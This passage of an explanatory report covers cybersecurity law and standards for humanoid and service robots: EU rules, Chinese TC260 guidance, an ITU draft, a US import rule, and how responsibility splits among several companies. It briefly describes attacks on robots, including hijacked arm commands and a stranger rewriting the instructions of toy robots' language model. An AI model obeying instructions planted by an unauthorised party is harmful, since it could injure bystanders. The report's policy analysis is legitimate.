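A server that lets any customer act as the owner of any robot clearly fails the first of these, even though the act doesn't mention ownership bindings. An update file that anyone can forge would fail the last. The maker also has to publish a policy for receiving reports from researchers, and normally has to provide security updates for at least five years.

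Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in robots sold earlier. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The other requirements apply only to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies an older one, so most of them won't apply to a G1 bought in 2026.

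The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. UniBLEed, the Shark certificates and the DJI broker would probably not have triggered it, because nobody has shown that criminals used them. A maker that keeps poor logs will also have less to report, because it will find less evidence of attacks.

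The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, deals with injury and is also binding. It applies from 20 January 2027. According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a Japanese news report, the control systems of machines, including robots, must not create a dangerous situation even when a malicious outsider interferes. The regulation also requires that neither a connected remote device nor the loss of a wireless control signal make the machine dangerous. The maker of a humanoid therefore has to decide what the robot does when its commands stop, and show that this is safe. Simply cutting the power to a standing robot would be hard to defend as safe.

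If a stranger secretly watches through a robot's camera, only the Cyber Resilience Act clearly applies, because the robot makes no dangerous movement. If the stranger makes the robot walk into somebody, the Machinery Regulation applies too. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums, but it is less clear how authorities will treat a humanoid sold for housework. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products made exclusively for defence, so the Vision 60, which both armed forces and security teams use, could be covered or exempt depending on the version.

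### Standards, drafts and an import rule

China has moved towards standards for humanoids, but so far without binding duties on cloud access. In February 2026 it published the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System, which TechNode describes as the country's first national framework of this kind, covering core technologies, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. A standard system is a plan of the standards a country intends to have, so a maker can't comply with it as it could with a finished standard.

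A month later TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a research report on the security of industrial embodied AI, meaning factory robots that perceive their surroundings and make decisions. The committee notes that no country has a security policy specifically for such machines. It warns that attackers could exploit weaknesses in communication protocols to get between a controller and a robot arm, change the arm's path and cause a collision. It also describes a subtler attack, in which small disturbances to network timing put several machines out of step. Both warnings rest on reasoning, as the committee gives no incidents or measurements for either.

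To counter hijacked commands, TC260 recommends encryption, authentication and access control. It proposes a new standard that would cover devices from joining the network to retirement and limit each one to the minimum access it needs to other devices. It also wants operators' permissions to change with the task, and electronic fences around dangerous operations. But it doesn't specifically address makers' clouds, so a robot company could follow all of this inside a factory and still run a server that doesn't check which customer owns which robot. The committee also lists GB/T 45502-2025, an existing national standard on information security for service robots. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so this one is not binding on makers by itself.

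The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, is drafting a recommendation called X.sg-eAI on security for embodied AI. A listing for *X.sg-eAI* (2026), a contribution from the Chinese state research academy CAICT, shows that the academy proposed text on the "capability layer" for a June 2026 meeting. Only the union's members can read the text, so outsiders can't yet tell what the draft would require of a cloud service. The union's recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

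| Document | Status | Would a maker have to check who owns a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding EU law, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes, in effect |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding EU law from 20 January 2027 | Where a stranger's access could cause injury |
| GB/T 45502-2025 | Recommended Chinese standard | Not by law |
| Humanoid standard system | Plan for future Chinese standards | No |
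| TC260 report | Research report | No |
| X.sg-eAI | ITU draft | Not known |

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission put new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on an import blacklist in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk. A Unitree salesperson said that the company has licences for all its current models and that the rule restricts future ones. Unitree has said that it can fix the unencrypted radio link of the G1's remote control only in the next generation of hardware. If the salesperson is right, American customers could keep buying the flawed G1 but would have trouble getting its successor.

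### Who is responsible when several companies run one robot

European law applies mainly to the manufacturer, but a humanoid may depend on four parties. If a stranger gains access to a hotel robot and it knocks over a guest, one company may have built the robot, a second supplied the language model that chose the movement, and a third rented out the servers, while the hotel ran the robot and issued the accounts.

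The company that rents out servers usually secures its data centres and software, while its customers are responsible for their own settings. In the Shark case, Amazon's broker correctly enforced a bad rule that SharkNinja had written. Customers are normally responsible for stolen logins too. Fortune (2026) reports that credential theft is the leading technique against cloud management systems, cited by 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks. But a host can also fail. While testing the window cleaner, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used HOBOT's credentials on Gizwits, a platform that serves many manufacturers, and received the product description of another company's air conditioner. They couldn't repeat this later, so the cause is unknown. If it was a real fault, HOBOT could not have fixed it.

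A model supplier sees only text or pictures from a paying customer. When Azdoufal rewrote the instructions of the Eilik toy robots, the supplier had no obvious way to tell that the new instructions came from a stranger. The supplier can train the model to refuse some harmful requests, but only the robot's maker can limit which movements the model may start.

The operator chooses passwords, installs updates, runs the Wi-Fi and removes the accounts of former employees, but it can't inspect the maker's cloud and depends on the maker to announce flaws. Unitree blamed the Go1's leaked key on the company that ran the tunnel service, but owners had no contract with that company and most had presumably never heard of it.

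Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a robot's maker must secure the cloud software it is responsible for and take care when it builds other companies' components into its product. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer must check that the maker has met these obligations. But if a laboratory connects a G1 to its own policy server, the laboratory has to secure that server.

Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan for, and that creates a new danger, can take on the maker's legal duties. It is unclear when a new movement policy would count as such a change. Unitree sells the EDU version for customers to program, so a customer who installs a new policy on it could argue that Unitree planned for this. A hotel that installs the same policy on an ordinary service robot would have a weaker argument.

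After an accident, investigators would need to know which account sent the request, what the model output, what the server passed on and what the robot received. Four companies may hold those records and keep them for different lengths of time. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine itself to log some events, such as changes to its safety software. Contracts largely determine what records the model supplier and the host must keep, and whether they must show them to the hotel or to the injured guest, who is not a party to those contracts.
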